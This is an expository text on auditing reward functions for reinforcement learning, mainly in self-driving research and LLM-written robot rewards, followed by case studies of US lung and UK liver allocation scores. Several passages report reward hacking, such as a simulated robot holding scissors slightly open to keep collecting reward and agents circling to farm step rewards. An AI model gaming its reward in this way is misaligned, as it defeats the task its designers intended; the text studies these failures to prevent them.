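Before training anything, an engineer can calculate the total reward a function would give a few imagined outcomes and check whether the totals make sense. Knox and colleagues did this for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, including every one they could find in the leading robotics and machine-learning journals and conferences. They studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for details.

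Their audit uses eight checks. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward function, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for behaviour that is supposed to help, instead of for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers had such rewards |
| 2. Wrong preferences | Two outcomes that people would rank the other way round | 7 of 9 functions |
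| 3. Wrong attitude to risk | An indifference point far from what people would accept | All 9 functions were too lenient |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad habits in a trained system that raise its score | One example, and no catastrophic ones |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but has no term | No count |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Weights adjusted until one learning program behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
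| 8. Incomplete description | No full account of the reward, the discount on later rewards, the time step or what ends a trip | 9 of 10 papers |

A function with separate penalties for collisions and repair bills, for example, fails the sixth check because it counts the damage to the car twice.

### Crashing, parking and the indifference point

To test how a reward function ranks outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* shows how easily adding up rewards can reverse that ranking. If a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for crashing, the crash scores 3 and the parked car scores 0.

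This comparison was possible for nine of the ten closely studied functions, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher. In the function by Min, Kim and Huh, a car earns up to 1 point per time step for speed and loses 10 points for a collision, so ten steps at full speed offset the penalty for a crash.

A function can rank the two outcomes correctly and still accept far too much risk. The indifference point, which analysts use when they ask people about lotteries, measures this. Here it is the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected utility:

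U(parked) = p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(crash)

Suppose a successful trip scores 100, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. Then 0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3. Driving scores higher than parking whenever more than one trip in three succeeds. To turn this into a crash rate, Knox and colleagues use

Distance per crash = [p/(1 − p) + 0.5] × trip length

The first term is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash. With p = 1/3 and 10 km trips, a crash every 10 km is acceptable under the reward function.

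The values of 100 and −50 come from a published function, but it also deducts 50 when the car runs out of time. A car that stays parked therefore gets the same penalty as one that crashes, and this was one of the seven functions that scored the crash higher than staying parked.

If the designer wanted no more than one crash every 100,000 km, the crash penalty in the example would have to be about a million points instead of 50. Even that might not work, because some learning programs clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. With a range of −1 to 1, a penalty of a million becomes a penalty of 1, the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

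The two functions that ranked the crash below the parked car also penalized collisions lightly. One of them, for crossing road junctions, gives 1 point for a successful crossing, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each time step. A car that waits out the 20-second limit loses 1 point. By a rough calculation, driving scores higher on average than waiting even if about one crossing in six ends in a collision.

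Knox and colleagues compared the functions with estimates of how often people crash. Society allows sober 16-year-olds to drive and forbids drunk ones, so the crash rate it tolerates probably lies between theirs. None of the nine functions required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as that driver and still meet the strictest function's standard.

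These figures are approximate. The researchers estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the sober rate by 37, and assumed a trip length of 1 km where a paper gave too little information. One of the nine functions was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. But only very large errors could close a 2,000-fold gap.

Engineers have a practical reason to keep the penalty for a crash low, because a program that has just started learning crashes constantly. If the penalty is very large, the program may learn to stay still, which is the right choice given how badly it drives, and never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues reply that a penalty small enough for a program at this stage is too small for one that drives competently, while the harm done by a crash doesn't depend on how well the program drives. They suggest starting with a program that already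 drives tolerably, or raising the penalty from a small value to its true value during training. They leave it to later research to show that this works.

Discounting can also weaken a crash penalty. Most of the driving programs multiply future rewards by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay, which makes learning more stable. With a factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a crash 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its full penalty, and one 46 seconds away counts for a hundredth. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations because the true cost of a crash doesn't shrink with delay. Knox recommends that designers also judge completed trips without discounting, even if the learning program needs it.

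### Rewarding the method instead of the result

A program that has never reached its destination has no feedback on which of its actions were useful. Engineers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called **reward shaping**. In the driving papers, these rewards were for staying in the centre of the lane, overtaking, steering straight or avoiding lane changes.

Reward functions for driving can encourage habits that usually go with good driving but are sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Researchers reported that their car in one racing game didn't take the best line because the reward kept it near the centre of the track.

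Real attributes also conflict with one another, as when braking for safety makes a trip slower. But if their weights are correct, trading some of one for more of another can improve the overall outcome. A program that collects more shaping reward, however, can make the outcome worse, because nobody wants the rewarded habit for its own sake.

Knox illustrates the problem with an agent that should reach a goal square as quickly as possible. A reward of −1 for every step until it arrives describes this task exactly. A designer might instead give 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The agent then earns the most by stepping back and forth forever, like the racing boat that circled its lagoon.

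In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives every state a number according to how promising it looks. The extra reward for each step is

Bonus = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is minus the number of squares left to the goal. A step towards the goal earns 1 and a step away loses 1, so going back and forth earns nothing. Over a whole route, all the intermediate values cancel, and the total bonus is Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ is zero wherever an episode can end, every route from the same start gets the same total. The bonus can't change which route is best, but it tells the agent sooner whether it is making progress.

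The condition on the end of an episode is easy to miss. Suppose a car starts ten squares from its goal and crashes two squares from it. If the designer leaves Φ at −2 for the crash and −10 for a car that never moves, crashing earns a bonus of 8 and staying parked earns 0. Knox warns that designers often overlook the theorem's other assumptions too, including that the program can store a separate value for every state. Most driving programs use neural networks, which have to estimate these values.

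Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, but only two acknowledged it. None separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Knox recommends writing the true reward first, keeping the shaping in a separate function, and plotting both totals during training. If the shaped total rises while the true total falls, the shaping is misleading the program.

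### Tuning by trial and error

Adjusting a reward function's weights until a trained program behaves well can catch obvious loopholes, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic ones in the driving papers. But this method tests the reward function with only one learning program, one set of settings and a few environments.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the consequences of designing reward functions by trial and error. Of the 24 reinforcement-learning experts they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function. The researchers call a reward function overfit if another function would do worse in the designer's test setting but better across a wider range of settings.

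A test for overfitting used a small game in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

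The researchers generated 5,196 such functions and trained agents on them with different learning algorithms and settings. The best functions in one setting were not the best in another, and a function's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in the next. Some functions did badly with a discount factor of 0.99 and well with 0.8.

They then asked 30 experts to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and to train the best agent they could. Of the experts, 68% overfit their reward functions. One expert first tried a reward function that scored 138,092, but ended up choosing one that scored only 1,031 with the same algorithm.

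More seriously, 53% wrote functions that failed to describe the task, so even a perfect learner would have behaved wrongly. Most of the experts (83%) had ranked the four states by how desirable they were. One expert gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both.

A learning program maximises total reward over time, so even this sensible-looking ranking can favour the wrong plan. In the harder version of the game, the food is 15 steps from the water, and on about four trips in five the agent becomes thirsty before it arrives. Even on a successful trip, it earns only about 4.5 on the way and 10 while eating, then loses 15 on the thirsty walk back. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats earns up to 0.3 at every step. Under this expert's function, staying by the water is the better plan, although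 its true score is zero.

The percentages come from one small game and may differ elsewhere, although these experts, unlike most designers, knew exactly what the true score was.

Overfitting also makes research results harder to trust. If a team tunes a reward function using its own algorithm and then compares that algorithm with another on the same reward function, the comparison favors the team's algorithm.

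Knox and colleagues still accept trial and error in two cases. Engineers can use it to tune shaping rewards that they keep separate from the true reward. They can also revise the true reward when they learn more about what they want by observing a program's behaviour, for example that they had forgotten an attribute.

Knox sketches another procedure for designing the true reward itself. The designer lists the simplest outcomes that separate success from failure, combines them in a weighted sum, and adjusts the weights until the function ranks outcomes and gambles as people do. The designer uses the crash and the parked car to set the weights, rather than to test the function afterwards. Knox presents this as a possible practice that nobody has yet validated.

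### What driving rewards count

The eight checks give little guidance on how to measure each attribute. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules, and identifies problems in each group.

The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which penalizes a slow bump against a post as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some researchers set different penalties for pedestrians, vehicles and objects. Others make the penalty grow with the square of the car's speed. A penalty based on the damage works in a simulator, but damage is very hard to calculate on a real road.

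Many reward functions measure progress by speed or distance travelled, so a car can earn reward while driving away from its destination. Measuring the straight-line distance to the destination only partly solves this, because the right route may bend away from it. The remaining distance by road is a better measure, but Knox and colleagues show that it can still mislead. A taxi that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out, though most passengers would much prefer the second.

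Nine of the reviewed publications left out comfort. Most of the publications that dealt with traffic rules covered only basic ones, such as staying in the lane and keeping to the speed limit. Many functions also rewarded a fixed target speed, regardless of traffic or weather. The reviewers found no industry standard that defines safety, progress or comfort in a form that a reward function could use.

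Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a continuous penalty for risk, based for example on how soon the car would hit something at its current speed. The risk penalty could count as shaping under Knox and colleagues' first check, since they classify rewards for keeping a distance from other cars as shaping. That depends on whether near misses matter in themselves. They do if they frighten passengers or pedestrians, and the designer can count them as an outcome. If they matter only because they can lead to crashes, the risk penalty belongs in a separate shaping function.

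These terms have different units, which makes their weights hard to choose. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing them all in money. The US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million in 2020, so a one-in-a-million risk of a death would cost $11.60. Some outcomes are harder to price, such as the penalties for breaking traffic laws, which include fines, lost time and occasionally prison.

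The audits cover published research, and most of the closely studied functions trained cars in simulators. The audits therefore can't show which reward functions companies use in commercial self-driving cars, if any, or which fixed rules and safety tests limit a learned driving system before it reaches the road. A company might find the effects of a bad reward function in testing, and a car might still drive badly even if its reward function is good.

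Records from public roads are more direct evidence, but they are incomplete too. When Knox and colleagues wrote, California required companies to report how far their cars drove between disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the car's automatic mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. A cautious safety driver who takes over early makes this figure worse but may prevent collisions. Neither disengagements nor collisions per mile measure comfort, delay or the effect on other people.

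### Rewards written by language models

Engineers can now ask a language model to write the reward function as a short program. Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted failures in two such systems, Eureka and URDP, across 20 tasks for robot hands. Both systems prompt a language model for candidate functions, train a simulated robot on them, and use the results to improve the candidates.

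| Failure | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| The robot learns almost nothing | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| The robot scores highly but fails the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |

In one task, the robot had to open a pair of scissors. The language model included a reward for the scissors being open, so the robot held them slightly open and kept collecting that reward. In another, the robot had to lift a pot, and the model wrote a reward for the pot's upward speed at each moment, which was too erratic for the robot to learn from.

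Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined functions written for small grid puzzles and found two common faults:

- **Reward flooding.** Small rewards for every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One function paid 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time.
- **Misreading the simulator.** The language model confuses the numbers that stand for actions, for example, or uses information that the simulator doesn't supply.

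Less often, the extra rewards were too small to guide the agent. The researchers tried to repair such faults automatically:

1. A language model writes a reward function.
2. An agent trains on it for 500 attempts at the puzzle.
3. A program checks the results. A high reward with a success rate below 20% suggests flooding or another loophole, and a low reward with a success rate below 10% suggests that the shaping is too weak.
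4. The language model receives its earlier code, the results and any warnings, and writes a new version. The cycle repeats up to three times before the full training run.

The table shows the success rates for five of the puzzles, averaged over ten runs.

| Puzzle | No shaping | Written once | Diagnosed and revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key and open a door | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
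| Find a key along a corridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| Unlock a door and fetch a box | 0% | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Cross four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

The full procedure helped greatly in the first two puzzles. In the last two, agents did best without any shaping.

Much of the gain came from including a general list of common faults in the revision instructions. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the numerical results, success fell to 69% in the door puzzle and 12% in the corridor. With the numbers and the list, but no diagnosis of the particular function, success was 88% and 71%. Success was higher still with the diagnosis, but that difference could have been due to chance.

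In a stricter test, they gave three language models the list and a complete description of the simulator from the start, and tried each model on two puzzles. Under these conditions, diagnosis and revision changed the success rate by between −6 and +16 points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Functions written with the full description also no longer misused the simulator's interface. Engineers should therefore start with better instructions, which take almost no effort. Repeated diagnosis might help with a difficult task.

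Automatic diagnosis can also damage a good reward function. Wang and colleagues tried their checks on simulated robots that learn to run or hop, tasks in which no single event counts as success. The program recorded a success rate of zero and a high reward, so it flagged a loophole every time. The language model then removed useful parts of the reward function. Replacing the faulty check stopped the false warnings but didn't clearly improve the results.

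Yang and colleagues try to prevent bad terms instead of repairing them. They trained robots on 14 tasks with many different reward weights and used the results to estimate which measurements affect success and which are only correlated with it. They told the language model to give the correlated ones a weight of zero. On six new tasks, the resulting functions led to an average success rate of 85% without any revision, about the same as that of the systems that learn from repeated trials. The average was 9% when the language model guessed the causes itself.

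The method first needed 4,200 training runs, which took about 50 hours on eight graphics processors. It can evaluate only the kinds of measurement included in those runs, so it wouldn't help with a task that depends on how a liquid flows if none of the measurements described liquids.

Yang and colleagues also tested the functions on recordings of a real robot that people controlled remotely. The functions gave a successful attempt a higher score than a failed one in 96.5% of pairs, compared with 53.9% for functions that a language model wrote without the causal information. As in the tests of EARS, though, the recordings may not include the tricks that a robot would find if it trained on these functions.

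## Organ allocation scores in use

Two scores for allocating donated organs have unusually detailed records of how they worked in practice. The US lung score gave patients with blood type O too few points because of a mistake in a simulation, and its administrators corrected the points within seven months. The UK liver score counts only the five years after a patient is considered for a transplant, which critics say disadvantages younger patients. An official review that ended in 2025 recommended large changes to the liver score.

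### The US lung score

When donor lungs become available in the United States, a program ranks the compatible patients by a score out of 100. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the national allocation rules, introduced this score on 9 March 2023. Under the old rules, patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor came first. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) points out that a patient 248 miles away could therefore get the lungs ahead of a higher-priority patient 252 miles away. The new score treats distance as one attribute among several. *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) lists the weight of each attribute.

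| Group | Attribute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25 |
| Outcome | Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Biology | Blood type | 5 |
| Biology | Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 |
| Biology | Height | 5 |
| Access | Being under 18 | 20 |
| Access | Having been a living donor | 5 |
| Efficiency | Cost of travel | 5 |
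| Efficiency | Distance from the donor | 5 |

The OPTN set some of these weights by consulting doctors, patients and others involved in transplants. It used pairwise comparisons from the analytic hierarchy process and revealed-preference analysis, which infers weights from people's choices. Both methods depend on people's answers, so they are subject to the biases described earlier. The 15 points for biology came from this consultation.

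The OPTN's lung committee wanted more evidence before deciding how much weight to give urgency, survival after transplant, and distance. Valapour and colleagues simulated six sets of weights, using patients who were on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019.

| Urgency weight | Outcome weight | Efficiency weight | Deaths on the waiting list | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | | | 435 | 195 |
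| 25 | 25 | 10 | 260 | 353 |
| 22.5 | 22.5 | 15 | 269 | 283 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 280 | 236 |
| 33.3 | 16.7 | 10 | 231 | 345 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 | 236 | 288 |
| 26.7 | 13.3 | 20 | 247 | 245 |

The committee chose weights of 25, 25 and 10, accepting 29 more simulated deaths on the waiting list than if urgency had counted double. In return, more lungs went to the patients likely to live longest with them. Choosing weights by their consequences avoids asking people what an abstract number means to them, but it makes the choice depend on the simulation.

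### How a weight of 5 became 0.455 points

A weight in this score is the most points an attribute can give. A separate scale turns the facts about each patient into a rating between 0 and 1, and the patient's points for that attribute are the weight multiplied by the rating.

For blood type, the rating depends on the share of donors a patient can't use. Type O patients can receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs suit patients of every type. Among lung donors in 2019, 50% were incompatible with a type O patient, 38% with type B, 14% with type A and none with type AB. If x is this share, the OPTN's original scale was

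Rating = (100^x − 1) / 99

For type O, x is 0.50 and the rating is 0.091, so a patient gets 5 × 0.091 = 0.455 points. A patient would earn all 5 points only if incompatible with every donor.

The OPTN scored blood type on the same steep curve it used for antibodies and height, so that most of the points would go to the patients who are hardest to match. This makes sense for antibodies, since a patient whose antibodies rule out 99% of donors gets about 4.8 points. But blood type never rules out much more than half of donors, so the upper nine-tenths of its rating scale went unused. The best and worst blood types differed by less than half a point, even though the listed weight for blood type was 5.

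### The error in the simulation

The committee had considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses the national data, had predicted that type O patients would do better under every version of the new score. In the simulations by Valapour and colleagues, type O patients' transplant rate rose from 1.54 per patient-year to between 1.84 and 1.93. According to Swanner, the committee believed that extra points would give type O patients too much priority over everyone else.

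The simulation was wrong because it let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. This removed the disadvantage that the points were meant to offset.

A rough calculation might have exposed the mistake. In the simulations, type O patients received just over 51% of the transplants. They can only receive lungs from type O donors, who make up about half of all donors, so practically every type O lung would have had to go to a type O patient. Yet the new score had dropped the old system's priority for patients with the same blood type as the donor. Valapour and colleagues did warn that their simulations might not predict outcomes for future patients, but the warning was general and didn't identify which result to check.

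In the first three months after the launch, type O patients received 276 lung transplants, down from 308 in the three months before, while every other blood group received more. Type O patients' share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%, although they still made up about half of the waiting list. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%. Type O patients were no sicker than others when they joined the list, but they were sicker by the time they got a transplant.

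The committee saw this in July 2023 because its monitoring plan included transplants by blood type. The overall total alone would have looked like an improvement, since Swanner's figures imply it rose from about 670 to 780. SRTR staff then found the error while investigating why the real figures differed from the prediction.

### Changing the scale instead of the weight

Raising the weight would have been a clumsy remedy because a type O patient gets only 9.1% of it on the original scale. Giving that patient 5 points would require a weight of 55 out of 100. Swanner reports that analysts tried weights from 0 to 20%, and that changing the scale generally helped type O patients more, without increasing deaths overall.

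The committee's leaders looked at 11 scales and sent six to the full committee. Two of the six based type O patients' points on recent urgency figures, and the committee rejected them because it would have had to keep updating the points. The table compares the other four with the original. A stretched scale divides every x by 0.50, so that type O gets a rating of 1. The first distance comes from lung offers after the launch, and the others are estimates.

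| Scale | Type O | Type B | Type A | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, steep curve | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 359 |
| Gentler curve | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 408 |
| Straight line | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.70 | 399 |
| Stretched, straight line | 5.00 | 3.83 | 1.40 | 467 |
| Stretched, gentler curve | 5.00 | 2.24 | 0.30 | 409 |

The committee chose the last one, which favoured type O patients most clearly without the extra travel of the stretched straight line. Its formula is

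Rating = (25^(x/0.50) − 1) / 24

Urgency can add up to 25 points to the score, but few patients get anywhere near that many. One of the rejected options would have given type O patients 1.25 points for their blood type because that was their median number of urgency points at transplant. They now get five, so blood type adds four times as much to a typical type O patient's score as urgency does.

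The new points took effect on 27 September 2023, eleven weeks after the monitoring report. To save time, the OPTN cut the public comment period from the usual minimum of 45 days to two weeks, and a team associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) corrected an older version of the simulator instead of waiting for a new one. Because this simulator relied on old data, SRTR also took real lists of lung offers since the launch and reordered them by the proposed scores. That method has a different weakness, because it assumes that a hospital would have accepted each organ at the same place on the list as before. Both methods predicted that patients with type O blood would be less sick when they got a transplant.

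### What the correction did

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared the 201 days before the correction with the 201 days after it. They adjusted for urgency, expected survival after a transplant, height, antibodies and hospital. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29% (confidence interval 13% to 47%). The rates for the other blood types did not change significantly, and type O patients still had the lowest rate.

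The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the OPTN had used the corrected points from the start. They kept the total number of transplants the same because changing the points doesn't increase the supply of lungs.

| Blood type | Change in transplants | Change in deaths on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| O | +57.8 | −4.6 |
| A | −48.5 | +4.1 |
| B | −9.5 | +0.7 |
| AB | About 0 | 0 |

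The correction made access fairer but left total predicted deaths almost unchanged, at 104.6 compared with 104.5 under the original points. Whether it was an improvement therefore depends on how much fairness between blood types matters. The estimate was unlikely to show a large change in total deaths because it assumed that patients with the same urgency and expected survival had the same daily risk of dying, whatever their blood type, and the correction mostly moved transplants between such patients.

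The new points also unintentionally narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter patients. Before the correction, a patient 175 cm tall received transplants at 1.65 times the rate of one 160 cm tall. Afterwards the ratio was 1.42, although the points for height had not changed. Lyden and colleagues point out that changing the scale or weight of one attribute in any composite score alters the influence of all the others, sometimes in unexpected ways.

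A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the new points caused any of these changes. For example, the supply of type O donors rose from February 2024, which would have helped type O patients anyway. Lyden and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the first four months of each period, which excluded those donors, and got essentially the same result. They couldn't rule out the effects of other changes over time, such as changes in which organs hospitals were willing to accept. A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence but would be hard to run, because patients in both groups would compete for the same lungs.

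The wider change from the old rules to the new score seems to have helped. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early evidence, reports more transplants, fewer deaths on the waiting list, and no drop in short-term survival after a transplant. It also finds that type O patients are still at a disadvantage, that lungs travel further, and that hospitals increasingly receive organs out of the order set by the score.

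### The UK liver score and its five-year limit

The UK introduced its National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018. Until then, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient according to estimated need. The scheme offers livers from donors who have died of brain death to named patients across the country. For most patients, the order depends on the transplant benefit score:

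Score = predicted days alive with a transplant − predicted days alive without one

Both predictions stop at five years (about 1,826 days), so the liver allocation score gives no weight to anything that happens later.

| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with a transplant | Real gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 years | 30 years | 27 years | 2 years |
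| Aged 65 | 1 year | 12 years | 11 years | 4 years |

The younger patient would gain 16 more years of life than the older one, but the older patient gets the liver. The limit leaves out most of the benefit a young person gets from a successful transplant, while the years they could survive without one still count against them.

PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. In its *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations explain that the scheme's designers chose five years because they lacked longer-term data at the time. The organisations argue that there is now enough data to give later years more weight.

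Researchers modelled the effect of age using the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit between 2002 and 2023, combined with synthetic data. They measured the severity of liver disease with UKELD, a standard UK score. All figures below are medians.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
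| Predicted survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

Both groups were equally sick, but the older patients' scores were nearly twice as high. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while still too well to qualify for the waiting list, which requires a UKELD of 49. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to expect one. The American and Eurotransplant liver scores did not prioritise patients by age.

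The table shows that, with the five-year limit, predicted survival after a transplant is almost the same for both groups, so it can't give younger patients an advantage. The difference in scores therefore comes almost entirely from predicted survival without a transplant. Removing the limit could easily reverse the order, because a younger patient would have to live only about 20 months longer after the transplant than an older one to make up the 611 points. This figure is rough because some younger patients would also survive for more than five years without a transplant.

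The prediction that older patients die much sooner without a transplant may also be inaccurate, because it comes from waiting-list records that have limited follow-up and may be biased. But if it is right, offering livers to older patients first prevents deaths in the short term. Death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups after the scheme began.

### Cancer patients and ageing models

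NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation and allocation in the UK, started its liver offering scheme with survival models that statisticians had developed in 2014. By 2020, the scheme's monitoring committee was concerned about the number of offers to named patients with liver cancer, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020). The organisation planned to re-estimate the models regularly, but the new estimates did not take effect until October 2022.

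In a 2023 letter in *The Lancet*, doctors called the algorithm's output implausible and asked for more transparency. The patient organisations cite the letter when discussing an "unintended consequence" for liver cancer patients. They say the scheme had adjusted the algorithm to try to correct this, and in April 2025 they were still asking whether the adjustment had worked.

The scheme uses separate models for patients with and without cancer, which makes such problems hard to avoid. The scheme also has to compare patients across the two groups, so a small error in one model can move every cancer patient up or down the list. Checking each model against its own data wouldn't reveal this, because each can fit its own group well. Someone has to compare similar patients, one with cancer and one without, and ask whether their order makes sense. Knox and colleagues tested driving rewards in the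 same way, by comparing a crash with a parked car.

In May 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant also set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though the effect was statistically significant. A variable that helps predict survival can still be a poor basis for priority. If being in hospital raised a patient's score, a doctor could increase the score by admitting the patient.

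### Did the liver scheme work?

Supporters of the scheme can point to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* from October 2025, which reports fewer deaths on the waiting list and stable survival after transplants for adults on the non-emergency list.

| Outcome | Before the scheme | Since it began, depending on the year |
|---|---|---|
| Died or became too ill within one year of joining | 10% to 11% | 6% to 12% |
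| Died or became too ill within two years of joining | 12% to 14% | 9% to 14% |

Deaths fell in some years, but the improvement did not last throughout the period. Survival 90 days and one year after a transplant showed no statistically significant change. This is reassuring, because a scheme that favours older and sicker patients might have lowered survival.

Much else changed over those seven and a half years. The pandemic suspended offers to named patients from late March to early July 2020 and later temporarily closed several transplant centres. Surgeons began to use machines that preserve livers outside the body. A growing share of livers came from donors who had died after their hearts stopped, and these livers go to centres instead of named patients. The score also determined only part of the allocation. About 2,400 of the 6,600 transplants in the period used livers that surgeons had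 accepted for patients the score had ranked first or near the top. A change in the national death rate could therefore have come from the score, any of these developments or a combination.

These figures also can't settle the argument about age, because deaths on the waiting list and one-year survival would look the same whether the livers went to people with 10 years ahead of them or 40. Monitoring that covers a shorter period than the score does can't reveal the harm caused by the score's time limit.

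The score also omits quality of life. The patient organisations accept that the scheme has reduced deaths, but say that some groups wait much longer than others and have a very poor quality of life. One patient, who received a transplant at 39, had waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year. Such a patient may be in little danger of dying soon, and so receive few points.

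### What the review recommended

The official review looked at whether to keep the scheme or change it. According to the British Liver Trust, it took in the views of patients, the public, doctors and nurses, and its recommendations went to senior managers at NHS Blood and Transplant. In September 2025, PSC Support published a response to a draft, which describes these main recommendations:

- Base priority on need, and measure need by quality of life and other clinical factors as well as UKELD.
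- Stop using age as an unadjusted variable.
- Bring patients with cancer and with unusual forms of liver disease into a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.
- Introduce an appeals process immediately.
- Provide a tool with which people can calculate a patient's score.
- Build a more flexible system that can respond quickly to new evidence.

Basing the score on need instead of benefit changes its purpose, so it could create new problems. A score based only on the risk of death would favour the sickest patients even if a transplant would do them little good. It would also keep people with long, disabling but slow illnesses near the bottom, which is why PSC Support accepts a score based on need only if it includes other factors. According to the review, doctors have no validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose, so it may not yet be possible to add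 it to the score even if everyone agrees that it is missing.

In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and implementation would follow. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 letter in *The Lancet*, leads the implementation with Lisa Mumford. NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) reported that its statisticians were helping to evaluate and introduce the changes. The recommendations were still plans at that point, but the earlier changes to the survival models were already in effect.

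### Finding and fixing errors after launch

The US lung score was easier to correct partly because the OPTN published its weights, scales and formulas. Anyone can work out that type O patients had 0.455 points, and why. In the UK, patient organisations complained that it was unclear how much each variable affected the liver score. A public calculator would help patients understand their position and let outsiders test the score with invented patients, as researchers in Scotland did.

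Both schemes had monitoring committees, but the lung committee had decided before the launch to count transplants by blood type after three months, and it had a prediction to compare with the result. Its more detailed plan for the corrected points called for a report after three months and then one each year for three years. The reports would cover deaths, waiting times, urgency at transplant and distance for every blood type, and show which donors' lungs went to which patients.

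Noticing a problem is of little use if nobody can change the score. The OPTN only had to replace three numbers in a table. In the UK, PSC Support says that adjustments agreed by the scheme's advisers had waited more than five years, and it calls for computer systems that can handle such changes. Changing a score quickly also has risks. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated its kidney and pancreas schemes in September 2019, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. The change affected the number of patients on the list for named offers, and staff took eight days to remove it.

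Appeals can protect individual patients until the score itself is corrected. US hospitals can ask a national review board to raise a patient's lung score, and by mid-August 2023 the board had approved exceptions to the biology points for 16 patients. Exceptions also make the score's effects harder to monitor. Hospitals obtained a disproportionate number of them for type O patients, especially before the correction, so Lyden and colleagues think the score's own disadvantage for these patients may have been larger than it appears from the transplant figures. A monitoring committee should therefore count the appeals for each group as well as the outcomes.

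## Health-risk scores and social media feeds in use

The errors in the organ scores came from a bad simulation and a short time limit. Designers can also go wrong earlier, by choosing a target because they already have records of it. US health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, but they built their scores from records of what each patient had cost. Facebook used records of what each user had clicked on, although it said it wanted to bring friends closer together.

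### Cost as a proxy for need

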